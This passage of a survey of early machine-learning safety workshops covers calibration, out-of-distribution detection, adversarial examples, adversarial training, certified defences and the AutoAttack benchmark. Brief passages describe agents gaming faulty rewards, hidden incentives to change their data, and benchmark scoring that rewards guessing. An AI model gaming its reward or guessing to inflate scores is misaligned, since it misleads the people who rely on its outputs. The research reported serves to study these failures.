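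By 2021, specification was also part of the call. The organisers of NeurIPS's *Safe and Robust Control of Uncertain Systems* (2021) wanted agents that could identify unsafe behaviour and learn to avoid it. One of their seven topics was how people could convey to an agent which behaviours are undesirable, and another included uncertainty about the reward function. Their examples of harm included a household robot hitting somebody, an online shop recommending dangerous products and a social media platform spreading misinformation. They hoped to connect AI safety with control theory, robotics and other disciplines. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave an invited talk, and Hadfield-Menell took part in the panel and a debate.

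### Talks and panels at Safe Machine Learning

The organisers of the 2019 ICLR workshop gave each part of their division one invited talk and one talk by the author of a submitted paper. Krakovna summarised all six talks. On specification, Hadfield-Menell described value alignment as a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system watches a person's behaviour and infers what reward they are pursuing. David Krueger presented a paper on hidden incentives for an agent to change the data it will face instead of doing its task.

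On robustness, Goodfellow argued for defences that change over time and for threat models that go beyond tiny alterations to an image. Avraham Ruderman showed how deliberately searching for the worst case can expose surprising behaviour in trained agents, such as failing to find the goal in a simple maze. Cynthia Rudin and Beomsu Kim spoke on assurance. Rudin argued that a model can be interpretable without losing accuracy. Kim and his co-authors had studied gradients, which measure how much each part of an input affects a network's answer, and proposed an explanation for why adversarial training makes them easier for people to interpret.

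One panel discussed what the areas of safety research had in common and concluded mainly that progress in interpretability would help with all of them. The panel also linked adversarial robustness to value alignment. An agent that games its reward has found a situation that scores highly but isn't what the designer wanted. That situation can be seen as an adversarial example for the reward function, with the agent as the attacker.

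If this comparison holds, some research on adversarial examples is also alignment research, and the near-term and long-term researchers whom the organisers wanted to bring together were working on parts of the same problem. But the panel warned that, although near-term and long-term problems are often similar, methods for existing systems might not be general enough to help with value alignment.

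The other panel, which discussed priorities, recommended more realistic threat models, better cybersecurity, and definitions of fairness that drew more on social scientists. It also wanted more complex environments for testing value alignment, and suggested asking an agent to build something new in the game Minecraft without touching what was already there. This is close to the vase problem from 2016, but with far more objects that the agent could break.

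### The papers at Safe Machine Learning

The accepted papers were much less evenly spread than the talks. Krakovna classed 5 of the 35 as long-term safety or value alignment and the other 30 as near-term safety:

| Krakovna's category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | 5 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Safe RL | 3 |
| Other robustness | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
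| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |

Sorted under the call's own headings, with safe RL counted as robustness, 22 of the 30 near-term papers belong to robustness, six to assurance and two to specification. The five long-term papers were on hidden incentives, gaming a faulty reward, asking an adviser for help, avoiding catastrophes in unfamiliar environments, and regulation. At least two of them belong to specification, but robustness still accounts for well over half of the total.

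The reviewers did not cause this imbalance. Half of the near-term submissions were on adversarial examples, according to Krakovna, as were 14 of the 30 near-term papers the workshop accepted (47%). The two shares were close even though the call did not name the topic and the reviewers included some leading alignment researchers. Krakovna gives no figure for alignment submissions, so it is unclear whether the reviewers accepted most of them or only a few.

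Research outside the workshop was similar. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map that groups scientific papers by which ones cite each other. They searched by keyword, then read titles and abstracts, and identified eight groups on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, containing 15,197 papers. The largest group had 4,406 papers, almost all on making adversarial examples or defending against them. Robustness research had grown very quickly from about 2017. Toner and Acharya suggested that the prestige of adversarial examples might have led researchers to neglect related problems.

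Their method probably exaggerates the imbalance within robustness. They searched for "adversarial example" but left out "distributional shift" because researchers in many areas of machine learning use that phrase. This made papers on ordinary changes in data harder to find.

By their figures, the three groups on reward learning had about 4,000 papers between them, so there was no general shortage of research on how machines can learn what people want. But most of it came from robotics, and much of it seemed to be done for reasons other than safety, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. The researchers therefore had little reason to consider sending it to a safety workshop.

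### Counting titles at UDL

The titles of UDL's accepted papers are public, though nobody published a breakdown like Krakovna's for the workshop. The 2020 list, on ICML's *Poster Session* page, has 140 titles, and the 2021 list, on the workshop's *Accepted Papers* page, has 108. In the counts below, a title counts once for a term if it contains that term or a longer word built on it, ignoring capitals, so "safety" counts as "safe". "RL" and "OOD" (out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data) count as the full phrases, with or without hyphens. The final column applies the same rule to the 35 *accepted papers* at Safe Machine Learning.

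| Term in title | UDL 2020 (140 papers) | UDL 2021 (108 papers) | Safe Machine Learning 2019 (35 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| uncertain | 29 | 23 | 1 |
| robust | 29 | 18 | 12 |
| adversarial | 12 | 6 | 11 |
| out-of-distribution | 13 | 19 | 2 |
| calibrat- | 10 | 11 | 0 |

Only two of the 248 UDL titles mention safety. One, from 2020, is about estimating uncertainty from few examples and whether an AI can tell cats from Covid-19. The other, from 2021, compares ways of using uncertainty in RL. So the organisers' change from "reliably" to "safely" had no visible effect on paper titles. No title in either year mentions rewards, preferences, fairness, privacy or interpretability.

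The two applications that the organisers kept naming, medicine and driving, also drew unequal interest. Six titles in 2020 and one in 2021 mention medicine or disease, but none in either year mentions cars or driving. Some of the object recognition papers may have used road scenes without mentioning them in the title.

Control researchers used the word "safety" far more often. At least nine of the 28 papers at the 2021 NeurIPS workshop on safe and robust control have "safe" or "safety" in their titles. So do four of the 18 papers at a similar NeurIPS workshop the next day, on robots and other embodied systems. Two papers appeared at both workshops. In control, "safe" has a technical meaning, usually that the system stays within stated limits, so authors may use it to say which problem they solved. Calibration researchers had a precise word of their own and did not need "safety" to describe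 their results.

Titles are a poor guide to what papers contain. At a workshop on uncertainty and robustness, 83 of the 140 titles in 2020 and 69 of the 108 in 2021 contained neither "uncertain" nor "robust". This doesn't mean that most of the papers were off topic, and a title without "safe" is likewise poor evidence that a paper had nothing to do with safety.

Krakovna knew the Safe Machine Learning papers, so her classification can be used to check the title counts directly. Three of the five papers she classed as long-term safety do not have "safe" or "safety" in the title. She counted 14 papers on adversarial examples, but only 11 titles contain "adversarial". One of those 11 papers is about fairness and uses a generative adversarial network, a method for producing artificial data that is unrelated to attacks. The title count therefore missed at least four of her 14.

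The counts for the UDL lists have similar errors. A 2020 paper by Damian Stachura and Michał Zając on adversarial examples for Atari games is almost certainly about RL agents, but its title does not mention RL. The only 2021 title containing "alignment" is about matching two probability distributions. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and colleagues, is on the same list and is about agents that learn the wrong objective, a central worry in alignment research, but it is counted under "robust" and "reinforcement learning".

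## What did the work on uncertainty measure and find?

The digit classifier in UDL's calls can be confident about a picture of a cat because of the last step in its calculation. The network computes ten numbers called logits, one for each digit. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

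The probabilities of the ten digits always add up to one, whatever the picture shows. Because of the exponential, a modest lead in one logit is enough to produce a high probability. If the logit for "3" is 2 and the other nine are 0, "3" gets a probability of 45%. If that logit rises to 5, the probability is 94%. The curve of a cat's back might produce the same lead as the curve of a 3, and the training would have done nothing to prevent this, because it only involved telling digits apart.

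In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small network on handwritten digits until it got fewer than 2% of new ones wrong. They then tested it on black-and-white versions of photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and on random noise. The network's average confidence in the digit it chose was 87% on the photographs and 91% on the noise.

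Some overconfidence is unavoidable in ReLU networks, a very common kind of network built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that such a network becomes almost certain about nearly any input if it is scaled up far enough. The network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. As α grows, the scaled input αx eventually enters one region and stays there. Each logit then has the form α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, so the largest logit's lead over the others grows in proportion to α, and softmax pushes its probability towards one. The proof does not apply directly to images, since a pixel has a maximum brightness, but it means that rescaling the outputs afterwards cannot fix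 the problem in general.

### Noisy data and missing data

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. If somebody wrote a 1 that looked like a 7, people would disagree about it too, and more training data wouldn't settle the matter. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to know which of many possible models is right. A network that has been trained on only three 7s with a bar through the stem should be unsure about the fourth, but a thousand more examples would fix that.

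A single softmax output does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Probabilities of 50% for "1" and 50% for "7" might mean that the digit is ambiguous or that the network has had too little training data. In a hospital, an ambiguous scan would be a reason to take a better one, while too little training data would be a reason to collect more cases or ask a specialist. The cat is not clearly an example of either kind, because training on a million more digits would give the network no information about cats.

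### Calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, defined a perfectly calibrated classifier as one for which, among all the predictions with confidence p, a fraction p are correct:

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Nobody can check this exactly with a finite number of predictions, since hardly any two will have the same confidence. The usual approximation is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the n predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin Bₘ, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

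ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Say a network makes 100 predictions. In 60 of them its confidence is 0.9 and it is right 80% of the time. In the other 40 its confidence is 0.6 and it is right half the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.10, so on average the network's confidence is ten percentage points away from its accuracy. Its confidence is too high in both groups, but the ECE would be the same if it were too low by the same amount.

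A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. If the ten digits are equally common, a program that ignores the picture and gives every digit a probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated. Researchers therefore often report the Brier score as well. It measures the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, and is best only when the classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 100% every time.

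Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were much more accurate than those of a decade or two earlier but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had average confidence close to its accuracy. A modern 110-layer network was right more often, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose as networks got deeper or wider.

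Their explanation starts from the loss, the quantity that training reduces, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising those probabilities, say from 95% to 99.9%. This makes the network more confident in general, even about new pictures that it gets wrong. In one run, the error on new pictures fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss on the same pictures rose because the network's probabilities got worse.

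Temperature scaling, a very simple remedy, worked best in most of their tests. It divides every logit by the same number T before applying softmax, with T chosen to give the best probabilities on examples held back from training. In the earlier example, with a logit of 5 for "3" and 0 for the rest, T = 2 cuts the confidence from 94% to 58%. The order of the logits does not change, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same.

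### Many networks instead of one

Temperature scaling adjusts a network's overall confidence but adds no information about which inputs are unfamiliar. Bayesian neural networks and ensembles are meant to provide that information by comparing the predictions of several plausible networks.

A Bayesian neural network starts with a probability distribution over its weights, called the prior. Training data narrow this to the posterior, which favours weights that fit the data. To make a prediction, researchers draw many sets of weights from the posterior, run the network with each set and average the resulting probabilities. They cannot compute the exact posterior for a network with millions of weights, so they approximate it. In variational inference, each weight typically has a mean and a spread, which training adjusts. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation. It switches off a random selection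 of units each time the network runs, and the variation between runs is used to represent uncertainty about the weights.

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several ordinary networks and doesn't need a prior. The networks are trained on the same data, each from a different random starting point. Training brings their predictions together on that data, but they are more likely to differ on other inputs.

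With several networks, the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated. Entropy, H, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and it satisfies

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. Suppose two networks each give "1" and "7" a probability of 50%. The average prediction and each network's own prediction have an entropy of one bit, so the disagreement is zero and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If instead one network gives "1" a probability of 100% and the other gives "7" a probability of 100%, the average prediction is still 50–50, with an entropy of one bit. But each network's own prediction now has an entropy of zero, so all the uncertainty is epistemic.

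### Calibration under distribution shift

Guo and colleagues had assumed that the data used for training, choosing T and testing all came from the same distribution. Nine researchers at Google and DeepMind, three of whom helped to organise UDL at some point, ran the largest early test of what happens when the distributions differ. Their paper, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), compared an ordinary network against temperature scaling, dropout, variational inference, ensembles of ten networks, and versions of dropout and variational inference that affect only the last layer.

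For images, the researchers used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes. They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity, which made 80 altered versions of each test set. The distortions didn't change the correct labels, so the researchers could still measure accuracy and calibration. The table gives the median ECE across the altered versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of them exceeded.

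| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Calibration got worse with distortion for every method. Temperature scaling did well on clean and slightly altered pictures, but its error rose quickly after that, as expected, because the temperature is a single number chosen on clean pictures and does not change when blur makes the network less accurate. Ensembles were the most robust. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated on heavily distorted pictures than ordinary ones, so the ensembles' advantage does not come merely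 from having more weights. Five networks gave most of the benefit, but all five must be trained and run.

The ranking did not hold on every dataset. On handwritten digits, variational inference performed best under shift, but the researchers could not get it to work well on larger problems. They also used 37 million records of online advertisements, replacing some of the entries at random. On these records, temperature scaling gave worse calibration than the ordinary network, with a median ECE of 0.113 against 0.097. Ensembles, at 0.100, were no better than the ordinary network, and dropout had the lowest ECE, 0.085.

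Their hardest test used DNA from bacteria. The networks were trained to recognise ten classes of bacteria, and the researchers mixed in sequences from 60 others. Even for the best method, an ensemble, fewer than 65% of the predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The newest designs, including Vision Transformers, were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues had studied in 2017, and they remained better calibrated after temperature scaling. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary pictures but better calibrated on shifted ones. More training data did not explain the improvement. When the team trained one design on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million pictures before adapting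 it to ImageNet, its ECE after temperature scaling stayed between 0.018 and 0.019. They suspected that the design of the network mattered more. The 2017 finding that better networks are more overconfident therefore applied to a particular generation of networks, not to networks in general.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A digit classifier's calibration cannot be measured on pictures of cats, because none of its possible answers is right. At most, the classifier can be expected to detect that the pictures are not digits. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* named this task "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

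A detector gives each input an anomaly score, and a user flags everything above some threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. For example, if two OOD inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two normal ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the OOD input scores higher in three of the four pairs. The AUROC is therefore 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

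A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when OOD inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector that catches 95% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones will, among 100,000 inputs, flag 95 correctly and 4,995 wrongly. About 98% of its alarms will be false.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline takes a classifier's largest softmax probability and treats a low value as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. It separated digits from photographs of cats and lorries with an AUROC of 95%. The digit classifier had 87% confidence in the photographs, but it was usually even more confident about real digits, so its probabilities ranked most inputs correctly despite being badly wrong. The baseline did much worse when the two kinds of input were alike. With a program that labels parts of speech in newspaper articles, it distinguished words in blog posts from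 words in the newspaper with an AUROC of only 61%.

Mahalanobis distance uses an earlier stage of the network. The layer before the logits describes each picture by a list of numbers, its features. The method has four steps:

1. Run the training pictures through the network and record their features.
2. Compute the average features μ꜀ for each class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ describing how features vary around those averages.
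3. For a new picture with features f, compute (f − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ꜀) for every class.
4. Use the smallest result as the anomaly score.

The matrix Σ adjusts the score for how much variation is normal. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 among ordinary pictures and another has a standard deviation of 1, a difference of 5 from the average adds 0.25 to the score if it is in the first feature and 25 if it is in the second.

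Papers proposing new methods usually reported improvements over the baseline, though often small ones. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) lists published results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on detecting photographs of house numbers. Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC from 89.9% to 93.9% in one paper, and an ensemble raised it from 90.6% to 93.3% in another. In a third paper, which averaged over many datasets, an ensemble scored 72.8% and the baseline 72.6%.

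### Two papers at UDL in 2021

House numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so detecting them is a "far" out-of-distribution (OOD) test. In a "near" test, the unfamiliar classes resemble the familiar ones. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) studied near tests, mainly with networks trained on CIFAR-100 that had to detect images from CIFAR-10. The two datasets share no classes, but both contain animals and vehicles. The best earlier AUROC on this test was about 85%, compared with 99% for house numbers.

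Researchers adapted a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 categories, to CIFAR-100 and tested how well it detected images from unfamiliar classes. Mahalanobis distance on the model's features gave an AUROC of 96%, compared with 92% for the softmax baseline. The researchers also scored 96% when they tried the task themselves. With one example image from each unfamiliar class, the model's AUROC rose to 98.7%.

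Much of this gain may have come from earlier exposure to similar pictures. A collection with 21,000 categories almost certainly contains plenty of cats and lorries, so the CIFAR-10 pictures were new only relative to the final stage of training. Earlier exposure cannot be the whole explanation, because an older network design trained on the same collection scored only 82%. But someone who wants to detect unforeseen things cannot supply example pictures of them.

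The same team's results on bacterial DNA are probably a better guide to practical use. They trained on ten classes discovered before 2011 and tested on 60 discovered after 2016. In real samples, 60–80% of sequences can come from unknown classes, so a laboratory would need to detect them constantly. Pre-training a transformer on unlabelled DNA raised the AUROC from 66% to 77%, but the method still scored the familiar sequence as more unusual than the new one in almost a quarter of pairs.

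At the same workshop, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) questioned in *No True State-of-the-Art?* whether any method could be called the best. They compared the softmax baseline, Mahalanobis distance and ODIN, which applies temperature scaling and slightly changes the input before taking the largest probability. They used the same network design for all three methods and tested them on 16 pairs of datasets, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar dataset. They then repeated the comparison with a tenth of the training data.

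| Result | All training data | One tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance beat the baseline | 14 of 16 pairs | 7 of 16 pairs |
| Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN | 12 of 16 pairs | 3 of 16 pairs |
| ODIN beat the baseline | 14 of 16 pairs | 13 of 16 pairs |

No method performed best on every pair, and Mahalanobis distance fell from best to roughly level with the baseline when data were scarce. Tajwar and colleagues suggested that this was because estimating the covariance matrix takes a lot of data. I think the results still show some consistency, because ODIN beat the baseline on most pairs in both conditions.

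Their two artificial examples are more convincing, because they show why no ranking of methods could hold in general. Both use points on a plane, with a line separating two familiar classes. In the first example, the unfamiliar points lie far from both the line and the familiar points. A linear classifier is most confident far from the line, so the softmax baseline ranks every unfamiliar point as more normal than every familiar one and has an AUROC of 0%. Measuring the distance to the nearest training point gives 100%. In the second example, the unfamiliar points lie close to the line, near a few stray familiar ones, and the baseline gets 100% while distance gets 32.5%. Tajwar and colleagues concluded that OOD detection was too broad a problem and that researchers should specify which kind of unfamiliar input they want to detect.

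Other speakers that day had doubts about Bayesian methods in particular. ICML's programme lists a talk by Christian Henning on whether Bayesian neural networks are "intrinsically good" at OOD detection, and one by Beau Coker titled "Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data".

### The wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argued that the whole approach was mistaken. In its account, a classifier's confidence reflects uncertainty about which known label fits an input, and its features show whether it represents the input in an unusual way, but neither establishes whether the input came from a different distribution than the training data. One co-author, Andrew Wilson, had helped to organise the 2018 workshop at UAI. Yucen Lily Li, the first author, is not the Sharon Li who organised UDL.

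In one experiment, researchers trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and lorries, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could identify dogs as out-of-distribution (OOD). It had an AUROC of 54%, hardly better than guessing. A network can tell cats from lorries using features that dogs also have, such as fur and legs. The researchers also tested 14 larger networks trained on ImageNet. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, confidence-based methods also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average.

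The argument also applies to ensembles and Bayesian networks. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which weights are right, and it shrinks as the model sees more familiar data. With unlimited training pictures of aeroplanes, dogs and lorries, it would vanish, even though the model could still be shown a cat. Li and colleagues found that a simple Bayesian classifier got worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures as they gave it more training data.

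Adding an "anything else" class helped only when its examples resembled what came later. In one experiment, a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Larger models did not solve the problem either. Even with labelled examples of both kinds and the features of a very large network trained on pictures from across the internet, a simple classifier fell more than five percentage points of AUROC short of fully separating ImageNet from a similar out-of-distribution set.

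This is a strong case against treating OOD detection as a general alarm, but a weaker one against using confidence at all. A hospital mostly wants to know whether a diagnosis is likely to be wrong, not whether the scan came from a new machine. If the network handles the new machine's scans correctly, flagging them all would waste a doctor's time. Uncertainty about the label is relevant to finding likely errors if it is reasonably well calibrated on the new scans.

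### From classifiers to language models

Li and colleagues found the same weakness in text. They used BART, a language model adapted to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96% of the time on familiar data. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples, the confidence-based methods also accepted more than 95% of examples from one unfamiliar dataset and more than 92% from another. Accepting examples at random at the same rate would have let in 95% of both. The first result may be fairly harmless, since that dataset uses the same three labels and BART may have labelled many of its examples correctly. The second dataset is for judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, so BART's labels do not fit it.

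Like the digit classifier, a chatbot uses softmax, but to choose each next token, a word or piece of a word. Those probabilities depend on phrasing as well as on facts. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" begin with different tokens, so the probability of either wording understates the total probability the model gives that answer. To compute an ECE for factual answers, a researcher has to either group wordings that mean the same thing or ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, and then mark each answer right or wrong. Grouping wordings by meaning is sometimes called *semantic calibration*, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), on the mathematics of temperature scaling, cites work on it in language models.

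Unlike the digit classifier, a chatbot can abstain by writing that it does not know. People call a fluent but false answer a hallucination. Good calibration does not prevent hallucinations. A model that answers 1,000 questions, each with 70% confidence, and gets 700 right has an ECE of zero but has given 300 false answers. These may mislead people unless the model states its uncertainty or abstains.

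How often a model should abstain depends on the penalty for a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining earns nothing. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, so it should answer only if p is above c/(1 + c). If the penalty is three points, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If there is no penalty, as on a test that counts only correct answers, any guess is at least as good as abstaining. A developer who chooses between models by their scores on such a test will tend to favour the ones that guess.

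## What did robustness mean, and how robust did models become?

Researchers at these workshops used "robustness" to mean two things. One was average performance under conditions that nobody chose in order to fool the network, such as how many stop signs it still recognises in photographs taken in fog. The other was worst-case performance, which a researcher might test by searching for the smallest alteration to a clear photograph of a stop sign that makes the network misclassify it.

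Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the two side by side. In slightly simplified notation, for a classifier f, a picture x with correct label y and a set of corruptions c such as fog or blur:

average-case robustness = average over c of P(f(c(x)) = y)

worst-case robustness = P(f(x + δ) = y for every permitted change δ)

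By then so many people worked on worst-case robustness that papers often called it simply "robustness". *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) points out that a network can withstand random noise and still fail against an attacker. Neither definition of robustness covers an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal.

### Changes up to a set size

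Most work on the worst case used one threat model. The attacker usually knows everything about the network, receives an ordinary picture x, and may replace it with any x + δ for which

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the list of changes to the picture's colour values, ‖δ‖ (its norm) measures their overall size, and ε is the limit on that size. The permitted pictures form a "norm ball" around x. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A common ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker move every colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to all of them.

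If the allowed changes are too small to turn a ship into a lorry, the original label stays correct for every picture in the ball, so a computer can score a defence without anyone looking at the altered pictures.

The defence that has lasted best is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described it as a minimum over a maximum:

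min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging change, and the outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing weights that do well even then. In practice, training repeats four steps:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around each training picture.
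2. Work out how each colour value affects the loss, and move every value a small step in the direction that raises it.
3. If a value has moved more than ε from the original, bring it back to the limit. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture.

The first three steps are an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst picture in the ball, and if it regularly missed, the trained model would seem more robust than it was. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different altered pictures, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on the same gradients would do much better.

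Their networks had to be much larger than networks that only classify unaltered pictures. Against the strongest attacks they tried, the networks correctly classified 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 pictures. They published both networks and invited other researchers to attack them.

### Proofs

A defence that withstands one attack may still fail against a stronger one. To rule this out for a given picture, a certified defence comes with a proof that no permitted change to the picture can alter the network's answer. Kolter and Wong had won a prize for one at the 2017 security workshop, but such proofs worked only for fairly small networks.

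Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a way round this. They did not analyse the network's insides at all. Their method adds random noise to the picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If the top answer has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, that majority answer provably stays the same for every change with an ℓ₂ norm below

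R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve below which a fraction p of it lies. Suppose there are two classes, σ is 0.5, and 90% of noisy copies come out as "stop sign". Then R is 0.64. If 99% do, R is 1.16.

This is because altering the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. When the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so only a limited share of the votes can change. Cohen and colleagues identified the network that would lose the most votes and showed that even it keeps its majority within R. They also proved that R is the largest radius anyone can certify from the two probabilities alone.

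The method needs no assumptions about the network's design, so it worked on ImageNet:

| ℓ₂ radius | Pictures certified as correct | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. Changing every colour value in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels by 4 levels out of 255 gives an ℓ₂ norm of about 6, twice the largest radius in the table. Adding more noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the picture, which lowers ordinary accuracy. Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the method estimates it by sampling. This means the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, which can be very high but is always below 100%.

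### AutoAttack

Most defences came with no proof, and their record was poor. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted 18 defences that three follow-up papers had shown to be weaker than reported. The original tests had often missed adversarial examples.

Softmax can cause this. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 leaves every answer the same but pushes the top probability so close to one that a computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, so the network looks robust. Researchers call this gradient masking, and a defence can cause it without its inventors noticing.

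In 2020, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, offered a standard test. They presented it at ICML's main conference and, according to ICML's poster list, at UDL under the name AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as lost if any of them succeeds:

- **APGD with the usual loss.** This is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with large steps and halves them when progress slows, each time going back to the best picture found so far.
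- **APGD with a new loss.** The new loss divides the lead of the correct answer's logit over its nearest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so that kind of masking stops working.
- **FAB.** This looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- **Square Attack.** This tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

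Using a variety of attacks mattered because some exposed weaknesses that others missed. On one CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary accuracy of 81%, APGD reduced accuracy only to 80% with the usual loss but to 41% with the new one. On another network, FAB changed no answers, but Square Attack cut accuracy from 79% to 20%.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test more than 50 networks from 35 papers, nearly all from recent leading conferences. For 48 of the 49 networks with no random component, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. The accuracy of one defence for handwritten digits fell from a reported 64% to zero. For the remaining network, AutoAttack found accuracy 0.03 points above the reported figure, which came from an attack that required far more computation. In nine further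 tests of defences that rely on randomness, accuracy was always lower than reported, by more than 10 points in seven cases.

Robustness was seriously overstated for about a quarter of the first group and slightly overstated for most of the rest. The field as a whole may have been worse, because some researchers did not reply or could not supply their networks. The network from Mądry and colleagues had a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 44% under AutoAttack, considerably better than several later defences that had been presented as the best available. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the main comparison under the 8/255 limit scored 60%. It also used adversarial training, with extra data.

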